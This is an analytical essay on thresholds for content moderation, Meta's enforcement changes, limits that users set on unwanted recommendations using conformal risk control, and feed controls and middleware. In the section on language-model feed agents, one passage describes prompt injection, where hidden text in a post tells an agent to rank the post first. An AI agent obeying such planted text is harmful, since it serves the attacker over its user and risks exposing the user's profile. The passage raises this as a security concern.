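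Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a condition that allows for them. Let q be the probability that the automatic decision is right, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that a decision is still wrong afterwards. Review pays if

q < 1 − r − c/L.

If an error costs 10, a review costs 0.5 and reviewers get 4% of decisions wrong, reviewing an automatic decision lowers the expected cost when that decision has less than a 91% chance of being right. If reviewers get 8% wrong, the threshold drops to 87%.

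In practice, q comes from a prediction too. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a second model that estimates how likely a language model's moderation decision is to be correct and sends the case to a person if that probability is too low. The paper calculates the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, but there are no equivalent figures for the cost of an uncaught mistake.

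Platforms also have too few reviewers to check every post. A hundred people who each check 60 posts an hour for eight hours get through 48,000 posts, or about 0.5% of a daily total of 10 million. C_h then has to include the value of reviewing another post instead, which is a shadow price like the one for a limit on harm. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a review queue for tweets with this constraint and ranks them by hatefulness score and engagement. It uses the logarithm of engagement so that a few viral tweets don't crowd out more hateful ones with smaller audiences.

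Many posts at the front of the reviewers' queue would still not be hateful. Of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hatefulness scores, an average of 38% across languages were profane or aggressive without targeting a protected group. Raising the threshold can't do much about these errors because they have the highest scores.

### When demotion is better than removal

Uncertainty about whether a post breaks the rules doesn't alone justify demoting it as a compromise. Suppose demotion prevents half the harm of a violation and does half the harm of a wrongful removal. Its expected harm is then the average of the expected harms of leaving the post up and removing it, so one of those two options is always at least as good as demotion.

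Demotion is worth using only if, compared with removal, it prevents a larger share of the harm than it does of the damage. It can do less damage because followers can still find the post and the author avoids a penalty on the account. If demotion prevents 70% of the harm and does 40% of the damage, and the two errors are equally bad, the platform should leave a post up when p is below 0.36, demote it between 0.36 and 0.67, and remove it above that. Demoting posts secretly narrows the middle range, because authors can't appeal a demotion they don't know about.

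### Fixing the errors instead of the costs

Many teams would rather not say how many wrongful removals equal one missed threat, so they can instead cap the rate of each mistake with an error budget. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) set up a hate speech filter to pass at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag at most 10% of the others, with as few human reviews as possible. After trying many pairs of thresholds on English text, they chose to allow posts scoring below 0.031, flag those above 0.80 and review the rest. On the English development data, these thresholds passed 4.8% of hateful posts, wrongly flagged 7.3% of the others and sent 13.4% of all posts to review.

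They capped misses at 5% of hateful posts and wrongful flags at 10% of other posts because they consider missed hate the more serious error. But the two percentages are hard to compare because the groups differ so much in size. If 1% of a million posts are hateful, the caps allow 500 misses and 99,000 wrongful flags, or 198 wrongful flags for every miss. Few people would knowingly choose that ratio, even if they think misses are worse.

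A budget for mistakes implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, even though nobody states it. One practical advantage is that staff can check whether the system has kept to the budget. If the threshold instead depends on a fixed ratio between how bad the two kinds of mistake are, the number of mistakes can rise without limit as more doubtful posts arrive, and the software will still be working as specified. With a budget, the number of reviews rises instead.

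The check matters because a budget that holds on one set of posts may fail on another. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues rewrote their test posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, keeping the meaning as close as possible, without changing the thresholds. The system's action changed for 26.5% of the posts. Reviews rose from 13.8% to 29.7% of posts, and wrongful flags rose from 6.9% to 10.4% of innocent posts, exceeding the 10% cap. The filter also missed less hate, 1.1% instead of 4.0%, so the fixed thresholds had the effect of lower ones for people who write in this mixture.

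Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues then tried sending a post to reviewers whenever its two versions led to different actions. This reduced errors in automatic decisions but gave the reviewers more work. They generated the mixed text with software, so real bilingual writing might produce different numbers. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on average error, but only if new posts resemble old ones in certain ways, and a change of language can violate that condition.

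### Which posts people should review

Yadav shows that if the aim is to reduce costly errors, a system should send reviewers the posts near the removal threshold rather than those on which people disagree most. The main test used the costs in the "abuse" row of the table: 5 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. A comment that splits raters evenly has a p of 0.5. Removing it costs 0.5 on average, the same as reviewing it, so review saves nothing. Most raters consider a comment near the threshold, at a p of about 0.17, harmless. Removing it and leaving it up each cost about 0.83 on average, so review saves about 0.33.

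Yadav compared two signals for choosing comments. The first was the lightweight model's uncertainty, measured by how close its score for a comment was to 0.5. The second was its uncertainty across six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was obscene, threatening or insulting.

| Signal | Success at finding comments that divide raters (chance is 0.50) | Average cost when used to pick comments for review |
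|---|---|---|
| The model's own doubt | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Doubt across six questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible choice | — | 0.417 |

The model's uncertainty did not help find comments that raters disagreed about. For example, the model gave a 96% chance of toxicity to a sarcastic comment thanking someone for showing that they lacked a working brain, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. Uncertainty was still the better guide to serious errors. Yadav describes its result there as close to the best possible, but it closed only about a third of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice.

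The advantage of picking comments with scores near 0.5 was also partly luck. Because the model is overconfident, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.24, which is near the threshold of 0.17. When Yadav corrected the scores and again picked comments near 0.5, the result was slightly worse than picking at random. A platform with calibrated scores should instead rank comments by the expected loss of the better automatic action.

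The model's own uncertainty performed best in 12 of the 15 cost combinations that Yadav tried. In the other three, a miss was only twice as bad as a wrongful removal, which moves the threshold closer to 50%. The six questions also have a narrower use than the table suggests. On 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset, they detected disagreement hardly better than chance, probably because they were written for toxicity and didn't match what people disagreed about there.

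### When raters split down the middle

Using the share of raters as p in the formula assumes that disagreement is uncertainty, which is sometimes true. For example, half the raters might think a blurred video shows a real killing, and half that it comes from a film. That question has a factual answer, which a reviewer can discover by finding the original clip.

In other cases, everyone understands the post, such as a joke about a religious group, but people disagree about whether it is acceptable. Asking a thousand more people would only measure the split more precisely. Yadav accepts that an even split reflects a conflict of values rather than a 50% chance that the action is objectively wrong. A reviewer who rules on such a post is exercising authority rather than discovering a hidden answer.

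A threshold t of 0.2 then gives any fifth of the raters a veto over what everyone else may read, rather than reflecting caution about an unknown fact. Many people would accept that if the objectors were the targets of a slur, but not if they were admirers of a politician whom the post mocked. The formula counts both groups alike, and whether the post is removed depends on whom the platform hired as raters.

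A defender of the formula could reply that whether a post breaks a platform's written rules is a matter of fact. This works better for a ban on nudity than for a ban on dehumanising speech. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, provided some evidence in 11 decisions it published in April 2025 and summarised in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Members all agreed that Meta should have removed three posts advocating violence during riots in Britain. They split over six others, including videos that misgendered transgender people and images of South Africa's apartheid-era flag.

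Those members had studied the same posts and the same rules, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the split. They may still have disagreed partly about facts, such as how likely a post was to cause violence. In one of the remaining cases, Meta had clearly made a mistake by removing a drag artist's video for containing a slur. The artist was using the word about themselves, which the rules allow.

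Yadav's data can't separate raters who disagreed about values from raters who misread a comment. But a system that minimises cost will handle many disputed posts without human involvement. At the costs above, it automatically removes a comment that 55% of raters call toxic. Yadav warns that relying on a model's confidence can keep satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from reaching the people who ought to judge them. A platform could keep a separate queue for disputed posts, with reviewers who explain their decisions publicly. That queue would cost more than it saved by preventing errors, so the platform would have to justify it on the grounds that some decisions need an accountable person.

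### Meta's higher threshold

Meta is the largest public example of a company raising its threshold. On January 7, 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company's automated filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would usually wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters took anything down, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

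Meta raised its thresholds for removing posts because of the number of mistakes it was making. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. That estimate excludes large spam attacks. Meta also switched off some error-prone systems while it worked on them, gave other classifiers more information, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

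Adding layers of review, like raising the threshold, reduces wrongful removals but leaves more violations up. Suppose two reviewers must both agree to remove a post, and each independently misjudges 10% of innocent posts and 10% of violations. Together they would wrongly remove 1% of innocent posts instead of 10%, but would leave up 19% of violations instead of 10%.

Free-speech groups welcomed the change. FIRE, an American organisation that discloses donations from Meta, had recommended reducing false positives from automatic flagging, and noted that Meta would also require more confidence before demoting a post. The digital rights group EFF (2025) had mixed views. It said that Meta had suppressed valuable political speech for years and that wrongful removals had heavily affected LGBTQ+ content, but that the old rules had also protected people from hateful speech and harassment that American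 law allows. It later criticised the changes Meta made at the same time to its hateful conduct rules. The Oversight Board said Meta had announced the changes hastily, and asked the company to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries at war or in crisis.

Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) says weekly mistakes were down by more than 75% by the summer. For teenagers, the company kept hiding bullying and some other harmful content without waiting for users to report it, in effect treating a missed post as more serious when the viewer is young.

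### Whether harm increased

Meta measures the harm that remains by prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content changed more over the following year and a half.

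| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | — |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | higher, no figure in Meta's summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and labelling |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
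| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). At face value, prevalence roughly tripled. Meta attributed part of the early rise to its effort to remove fewer innocent posts, which is what the formula predicts when a threshold goes up. But the change in labelling makes the summer figure hard to compare with earlier ones. In March 2026 Meta said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so the latest figure may reflect another change in method.

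SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, objects that Meta now measures prevalence against looser standards. If a platform stops banning an insult, posts containing it no longer count as violations, and prevalence falls even if people see the insult twice as often. SMEX concludes that the figures from before and after January 2025 aren't comparable. The objection is strong for hateful conduct, where Meta relaxed its rules on subjects such as gender identity, but weaker for graphic violence unless those rules changed as well.

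The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, predicted in early 2025 that the changes could lead to 277 million more harmful posts a year, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. In June 2026 the group published a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress, half from each party, in the six months before and after the announcement. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) gives the totals for abuse, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the categories.

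| Type of comment | Before | After | Share of all comments before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The headline finding was that abuse tripled and violent threats quadrupled. But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content. As a share of comments, threats rose by about two-thirds and bullying didn't rise at all. The counts still matter, because a lawmaker who receives four times as many death threats is no safer when friendly comments increase too. But they don't separate the effect of weaker moderation from the effects of bigger political audiences or a new administration in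 Washington.

Language models did the classifying, with about 79% accuracy. A steady error rate wouldn't create a fourfold rise, but it does make the exact numbers doubtful. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). This is compatible with the study, because the average across everything people view on Facebook can stay flat while abuse of a hundred politicians rises sharply.

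User reports made up for little of the lost automatic enforcement. Ynetnews reported that automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million in the six months after the change, while user reports of harmful content rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. At the error rate Meta estimated for December 2024, most of the missing removals would have been correct, though some would have been mistakes.

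### What a precision of 91% leaves out

In late 2025 Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff label a sample of removed items, sometimes with two people checking each item and a third breaking ties. The measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions.

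Meta also reports wrongful removals as a share of everything people post, and that share was below 0.1%. People posted hundreds of billions of items in the three months measured. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed up to 200 million of them.

The worldwide figures are hard to reconcile with the supposed 75% fall in mistakes in the United States. A precision of 90% means that one removal in ten is wrong, which is at the better end of Meta's estimate for December 2024. Moderation may have improved more in the United States than elsewhere, or Meta may have been counting mistakes rather than the share of removals that were mistaken. If a company makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 removals, then cuts its removals to 250 with the same precision, it makes about 38 mistakes, which is 75% fewer without any gain in accuracy.

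SMEX makes this criticism of the first-quarter results. Removals had fallen, with Facebook acting on 3.4 million items for hateful content that quarter, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Fewer wrongful removals benefit people who post, whatever the cause, but they aren't evidence that Meta's classifiers have become better at telling violations from innocent posts.

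Precision doesn't reveal the threshold either. Suppose a company removes 900 posts that each have a 0.95 probability of violating its rules and 100 that each have a probability of 0.5. About 905 of the removals are correct, so precision is about 90%, but the threshold is 0.5. Someone who mistook the precision for the threshold would conclude that the company considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a miss, when the real threshold implies that it considers them equally bad.

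Now suppose the platform raises its threshold to 0.9 and stops removing the 100 doubtful posts. Its expected mistakes fall from 95 to 45, while removals fall by only a tenth and 50 more violations stay up. A modest change could therefore produce a halving like the one Meta announced. To show where its threshold lies, Meta would have to publish the precision of the removals it was least sure about, separately for each rule, because the average over all removals mixes those with millions of easy cases.

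### Language models in place of reviewers

Besides changing its thresholds, Meta wants to automate at least 90% of reviews for some types of violation by the end of 2026, Wallace reports. It says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If people get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong. The models also cost less, so on average both r and c in the condition for review would fall, and more posts would be worth reviewing.

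Averages can hide the cases where people moderate better than models. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. These are insiders' complaints rather than measurements, but they fit the test with mixed Tamil and English. They also matter for the choice of threshold, because sending a post to a second model for review won't correct an error that both models make.

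Wrongful restrictions do more harm during elections, since a candidate can't recover a lost day of campaigning after the vote. During Brazil's presidential race in October 2026, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his reach. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring his opponent. In a court filing, it listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The two-hour review gives more weight to a wrongful restriction on a candidate than to one on an ordinary advertiser. The same reasoning would apply to a protest movement such as No Kings on its day of action.

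## Exposure limits that users set themselves

In all these cases the company chose the threshold. A platform could instead ask each user how much unwanted material they are willing to see and set the filter to match. The user then consents to the restriction, which answers the main objection to paternalism, and someone who wants a milder feed doesn't impose it on anyone else. Facebook's "Reduce" setting partly does this, but users can't tell from it how much less they will see. De Toni and colleagues propose letting the user pick α, the largest acceptable average share of unwanted recommendations. A statistical method called conformal risk control then finds a filter that keeps the average within that limit.

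### From a percentage to a filter

The method adds a filter to a trained recommender. Each candidate item has a score for a given user, such as its predicted watch time or the probability that the user won't object to it. The filter keeps items that score at least τ, and the recommender shows the best k of those, say 20. An item counts as unwanted if the user flags it after seeing it, for example by pressing "Do not recommend". If the user flags one item in a list of 20, the list's unwanted share is 5%.

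To choose τ, engineers set aside n past cases that they did not use for training and in which they know what people flagged. This is the calibration set. For each possible τ they work out R̂(τ), the average unwanted share of the lists that would have resulted. They then take the smallest τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average unwanted share after adding one imaginary case in which every item is unwanted. The extra case is there because the next user might be that unlucky. Suppose the calibration set has 199 cases and the user has set α at 5%.

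| Threshold τ | Average unwanted share in the calibration set | After adding the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.4 | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The method selects a threshold of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would have stayed within the 5% limit on the past cases, but without enough margin for a new one. The required margin shrinks as the data grows. With too little data, no threshold qualifies, because the imaginary case alone exceeds the limit. A 5% limit needs at least 19 cases, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999.

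The theorem guarantees that the average unwanted share for a new case will then be at most α. This holds however bad the recommender is, since a bad one just needs a stricter filter. But raising τ must never increase the unwanted share, the strictest possible filter must satisfy the limit, and the new case must come from the same process as the calibration cases. The last condition fails if people's tastes drift or a war fills the feed with footage unlike last month's. De Toni and colleagues assume that what people want to avoid stays the same, and advise updating the threshold regularly.

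### What an average leaves unprotected

The guarantee holds "in expectation", or on average. A 5% limit is met if every user finds one unwanted item in each list of 20, but also if five users in 100 see only unwanted items and the rest see none. Those five might reasonably feel cheated if they chose the limit to avoid sessions full of unwanted items.

The average also counts every flagged item equally, wherever it appears in the list. A dull advert for a mobile game counts as much as a video of a suicide. Weighting items by severity could correct this, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

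A more basic limitation is that the method counts only the items users flag. If a viewer with an eating disorder welcomes dieting videos and never flags one, the measured risk of showing those videos is zero. The method therefore gives people control over what they object to, which only partly overlaps with what harms them.

### Why a filter can empty the feed

De Toni and colleagues give a small example of how filtering alone can fail. A recommender predicts how much a user will like each of four videos, scoring video D at 5 and the other three at 1. The user would flag D, and has set α at 10%. With all four videos on the list, the unwanted share is 25%. Raising the score threshold above 1 removes the three harmless videos and leaves only D, so the share rises to 100%. The share falls below 10% only when the threshold passes 5, which empties the list.

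The example also breaks the assumption that a higher threshold never increases the unwanted share. The share rises when the filter removes something harmless, although De Toni and colleagues argue that removing items can't increase it. In a footnote, they mention a standard repair that gives each threshold the worst share found at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee by making the filter more cautious, and in this example the result is an empty list.

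With a score that predicted flags accurately, the software would remove D first. But real predictions of flags are poor, so a strict limit will often remove many good items along with the bad ones.

One solution is to replace unwanted videos in the recommendation list with videos the user has already watched and did not flag. If the list stays the same length and all the replacements are safe, its unwanted share can't go up. This depends on the replacements still being safe on a second viewing, and they usually are. In data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, users flagged a video for the first time on the second viewing in only 0.11% of repeats. In at least three-quarters of those cases, they had spent no time on the video at first, so they had probably scrolled past it.

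Even that 0.11% was enough to break the guarantee. The unwanted share went over the limit when the software could reuse any unflagged video, but stayed within it when the software reused only videos that the person had watched for at least a moment. Requiring the person to have watched half or all of a video left fewer replacements, which made the lists shorter.

Repeats also have drawbacks. New users have no viewing history, so the platform would have to ask them to pick some videos. A listener whose taste is moving from pop to jazz would keep getting pop. On Kuaishou, people spent longer on a repeated video than they had the first time, which suggests that repeats aren't always a burden. But repeats made up only 2.6% of what they watched, and nobody knows whether they would enjoy a feed with many more. De Toni and colleagues suggest using community-curated lists or videos a user has saved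 for later instead.

### What happened on Kuaishou's data

In a month of data from spring 2022, about 29% of Kuaishou users flagged at least one video using "Do not recommend" or "Report". Of those users, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100. The buttons take several taps to reach, and skipping a video is easier. But skips can't simply be used in place of flags, because flagged and unflagged videos had similar patterns of watch time. Kuaishou also didn't reliably act on flags, and about 8% of the users who flagged videos later saw one of those videos again.

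De Toni and colleagues tested their method on 5,657 users and lists of 20 videos, using scores from four different models. With every model, unwanted content on new data fell by at least the target amount. Plain removal tended to take out more than the target required.

Ranking quality also fell as measured by nDCG, which is higher when the videos people watch most are nearer the top of the list. It fell sharply as the target rose if the software only removed videos, and less if it also replaced them. Recall, the share of relevant videos that appear on the list, fell either way. To eliminate unwanted content completely, the software had to remove or replace every video. Some of the loss under replacement came from the set-up, in which old videos kept their old watch times instead of receiving new predictions.

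Two of the four models were trained on flags as well as positive signals, and they needed more replacements than the other two. De Toni and colleagues think flags were too rare for the models to learn much from them.

These results support the mathematics, but they come from one app and recorded behaviour, and no user set an α. The flagging rates also make α hard to use. For someone who flags one video in 1,000, a limit of 5% or even 1% changes nothing. The useful settings are fractions of a percent, and few people could say whether they want 0.05% or 0.02%. A platform might do better to offer a relative setting, such as "half as much as now".

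### How frequent reporters set the limit for everyone

Each user picks α, but the matching threshold depends on all users' flags. De Toni and colleagues compared people who flagged at least one video in 1,000 with those who flagged fewer. The frequent reporters pushed up the shared threshold, so at the same α the others got a larger reduction and lost more videos than their own limit required.

Suppose, for example, that nine users in ten find 0.2% of their videos unwanted and the tenth finds 5% unwanted, for an average of 0.68%. If everyone sets α at 0.34%, the majority are already below their limit and need no filter. But the average is above it, so the threshold rises until the average falls to 0.34%, with, say, 0.1% unwanted for the majority and 2.5% for the minority. Most users have then lost videos they didn't mind, while the minority still see about seven times as much unwanted material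 as they asked for.

If users' flags tighten everybody's filter, one person's caution can restrict what another person sees. Letting users choose their own limits was meant to avoid this. An organised group could also abuse the system by flagging videos in bulk.

De Toni and colleagues recommend calibrating on each user's own history when there is enough of it, but often there isn't. The average user in their data watched 7,417 videos in the month, or about 370 lists of 20. With 370 cases, the smallest limit the formula can guarantee is 0.27%, even for someone who has flagged nothing. Most people who flag videos are already well below that. A personal threshold therefore suits heavy reporters or people with years of history, and others would have to share one with similar users. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026) lists two newer approaches, one that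 adapts the threshold as a person uses the system and another that first learns how risk varies from case to case.

### Do the existing buttons work?

These limits depend on users pressing buttons and on the platform responding. The best-known study of whether platforms respond is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), written for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. According to DataEthics, it used data from 22,722 volunteers on YouTube and more than 560 million recommended videos. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* gives the main results.

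| Control on YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

In a survey of 2,757 participants, 39.3% felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations. Some buttons worked better than they thought, but others did have almost no effect. Blocking a channel may have worked best because it is the clearest instruction, though other channels can still supply the same kind of video.

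A newer study, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found a much stronger effect on TikTok using automated accounts in the mobile app. The researchers first trained an account to show interest in a topic, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts and made each behave differently, so that any later difference in the feeds came from the behaviour. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a feed with no personalisation, even though those accounts had watched each video before rejecting it.

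In fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten and no better in the other five. Real users are unlikely to match these results. The automated accounts rejected every video on the topic for 200 videos in a row, which almost nobody on Kuaishou came close to doing, and TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. The gap between TikTok's results and YouTube's may come from differences between the platforms, the four years between the studies or the way each study measured success.

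Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had been skipping, the topic came back in all five runs on cooking, four of five on fitness and two of five on betting. It came back less often on cooking and fitness if the account had used the button. Whether this is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has rediscovered cooking wants the recipes back, but someone who rejected betting videos to stop gambling, and then watched one in a weak moment, needs the rejection to stay in force. TikTok's software can't distinguish these two people by what they watch, but TikTok could ask users how long they want a rejection to last.

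### Telling the feed what to show

Platforms have recently begun to accept requests in ordinary language. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced "Dear Algo". A user writes a public post that begins with those words and says what they want to see more or less of, and their feed is adjusted for three days (Meta, 2026). Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Public requests are awkward for anyone who wants fewer posts about miscarriage or drinking. In June Threads added a private version that lasts one, three or seven days, according to the Ukrainian round-up *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026). A recovering alcoholic who wants no posts about drinking would still have to renew the request at least once a week.

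Instagram's version lets people see and edit the topics behind their recommendations. It reached the main feed in June, but users can't use it to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt, and Facebook may also ask people what they liked or disliked about a post after they press "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

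These tools are easier to use than α because people can name what bothers them instead of choosing a percentage. But they don't guarantee a result, and somebody who asks for fewer stressful news stories can't check how many fewer arrived. The companies also have reasons to offer some controls and not others. Controls that improve the choice of topics can increase engagement, while a feed limited to followed accounts may reduce it. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters in September that dropping the algorithmic feed would make the app less engaging (Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). He is probably right, but a less engaging app would help users who are trying to spend less time on it.

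### Letting somebody else rank or label

Users can also hand these decisions to a third party. Besides custom feeds, which anyone can build, Bluesky offers labelling services run by outside groups that attach tags such as "rude" or "spider" to posts or accounts. A subscriber decides whether each label should hide a post, put a warning on it or do nothing. Someone with arachnophobia can therefore hide posts labelled "spider" without changing what other readers see, and a person who distrusts one labeller can try another. Bluesky's own moderation still applies to everyone who uses its app.

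Outside services that sit between the platform and the user are called middleware. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) says that adoption of middleware has largely stalled, apart from Bluesky's custom feeds. Conventional recommenders need records of what millions of people clicked, and platforms refuse to share those records, citing competition and data-protection law.

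Lazar and colleagues think language models remove this obstacle, because a model can assess from a post's content whether it suits someone, without data on who else clicked on it. They propose giving each person a software agent that searches many sites and assembles a single feed. The agent would keep a record of what it had recently shown the person and a written description of their preferences, which they could read and correct. The person could also ask why an item had appeared, and then change the rule responsible.

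Lazar and colleagues also answer several objections, with mixed success. They expect falling costs to make such agents affordable, and the cheap open models now available support that expectation. They admit they have no easy solution for users who would rather not explain what they want. Security is a harder problem. A post can contain hidden text that instructs the agent to rank it first (prompt injection), and a hijacked agent would hold a detailed profile of its user. They call this threat serious but not clearly worse than the status quo, a comparison that is hard to assess until people use such agents widely. A large technology company could also own the agent, in which case users would have exchanged one powerful intermediary for another.

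The evidence so far is indirect, but Popowski and colleagues' interviews about Bluesky feeds suggest that language models can draw out what people want when they are willing to talk to the models.

### Most people keep the default

Lazar and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that only a small minority of users adopt the controls they are offered. The share depends on the control. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had already been using the chronological feed, which takes a couple of taps to select, but fewer people will use a setting in a submenu.

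Suppose a platform with 100 million users lets them choose α, and 5% of them ever change it. The default then sets the limit for the other 95 million. The designer still makes the most important decision, however finely users can adjust the setting, and on Threads the designer's choice applies again each time a user's request expires. A platform needs some default, so the practical question is how to choose it.

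Users who change the setting may be unusually sensitive or unusually tolerant, so a default copied from their choices may not suit everyone else. The platform would learn more by asking a random sample of users to choose before they see their feed. It could then give everyone else the most common or median answer, which would tie the default to what users say they want. The designer could still influence the answers through the wording of the question, and users who had never seen the filtered feed would have to guess what they might miss.

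A platform could also make everyone choose their limits when they sign up. There would then be no default, but many people will tap whatever gets them to the app fastest, so the order and wording of the options will partly influence what they choose, as a default would.

### Harm to other people

A limit that users set on their own feeds can't protect other people. Users who enjoy posts attacking a minority don't object to them, so a feed full of such posts can satisfy even the strictest α. X's penalty for predicted reports has the same weakness.

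Settings also protect targets of abuse less than they may seem to. A woman who hides all threats against her no longer has to read them, but the people making them are as dangerous as before, and she may miss a warning. Outside agents could weaken protection further by finding material elsewhere on the web after a platform has taken it down. Lazar and colleagues say that policy or protocol can forbid pathological designs, and so concede that some limits have to bind users whether or not they choose them.

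A workable system therefore has two layers. The platform first removes or demotes material that endangers others, under its own rules or the law, using thresholds that weigh the harm from each kind of error. The user's settings then apply to what remains.

### Minors and the Meta settlement

Letting users set their own limits also assumes that they are competent to choose. Platforms and courts have begun to divide that choice among teenagers, their parents and the company. On August 26, 2026, Meta settled a case brought by state attorneys general over harm to children, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

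Some of the terms let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. Others override teenagers' choices by requiring Meta to restrict their access at night, limit their daily time on its apps and hide like counts from them by default. Within a year, Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart. Its night-time and daily limits will become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules. This addresses a company's concern that it will lose teenagers to a rival if it protects them.

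This month, Instagram is giving teenagers in the United States a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default, but the teenager can still open the algorithmic one (Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). The new feed will therefore help teenagers who want to avoid the algorithmic feed more than those who don't.

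Critics quoted by Bansal and Hendrix say that the settlement relies too heavily on parents. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law organisation objects that it leaves in place default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. The evidence on defaults supports her objection. Teenagers will keep the algorithmic feed if their parents don't use the supervision tools and they don't change the setting themselves, and some of these teenagers may need protection most. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the reports will apparently be confidential, so outsiders may never learn how many teenagers changed the setting.

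In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reports that some observers object from the opposite side, worrying that the states won concessions that would have failed constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had imposed them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. They don't have to make that version the default. The same platforms must assess the systemic risks their services pose, including risks to elections, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender.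 The Act doesn't state how much user choice a platform may remove for a given reduction in risk.

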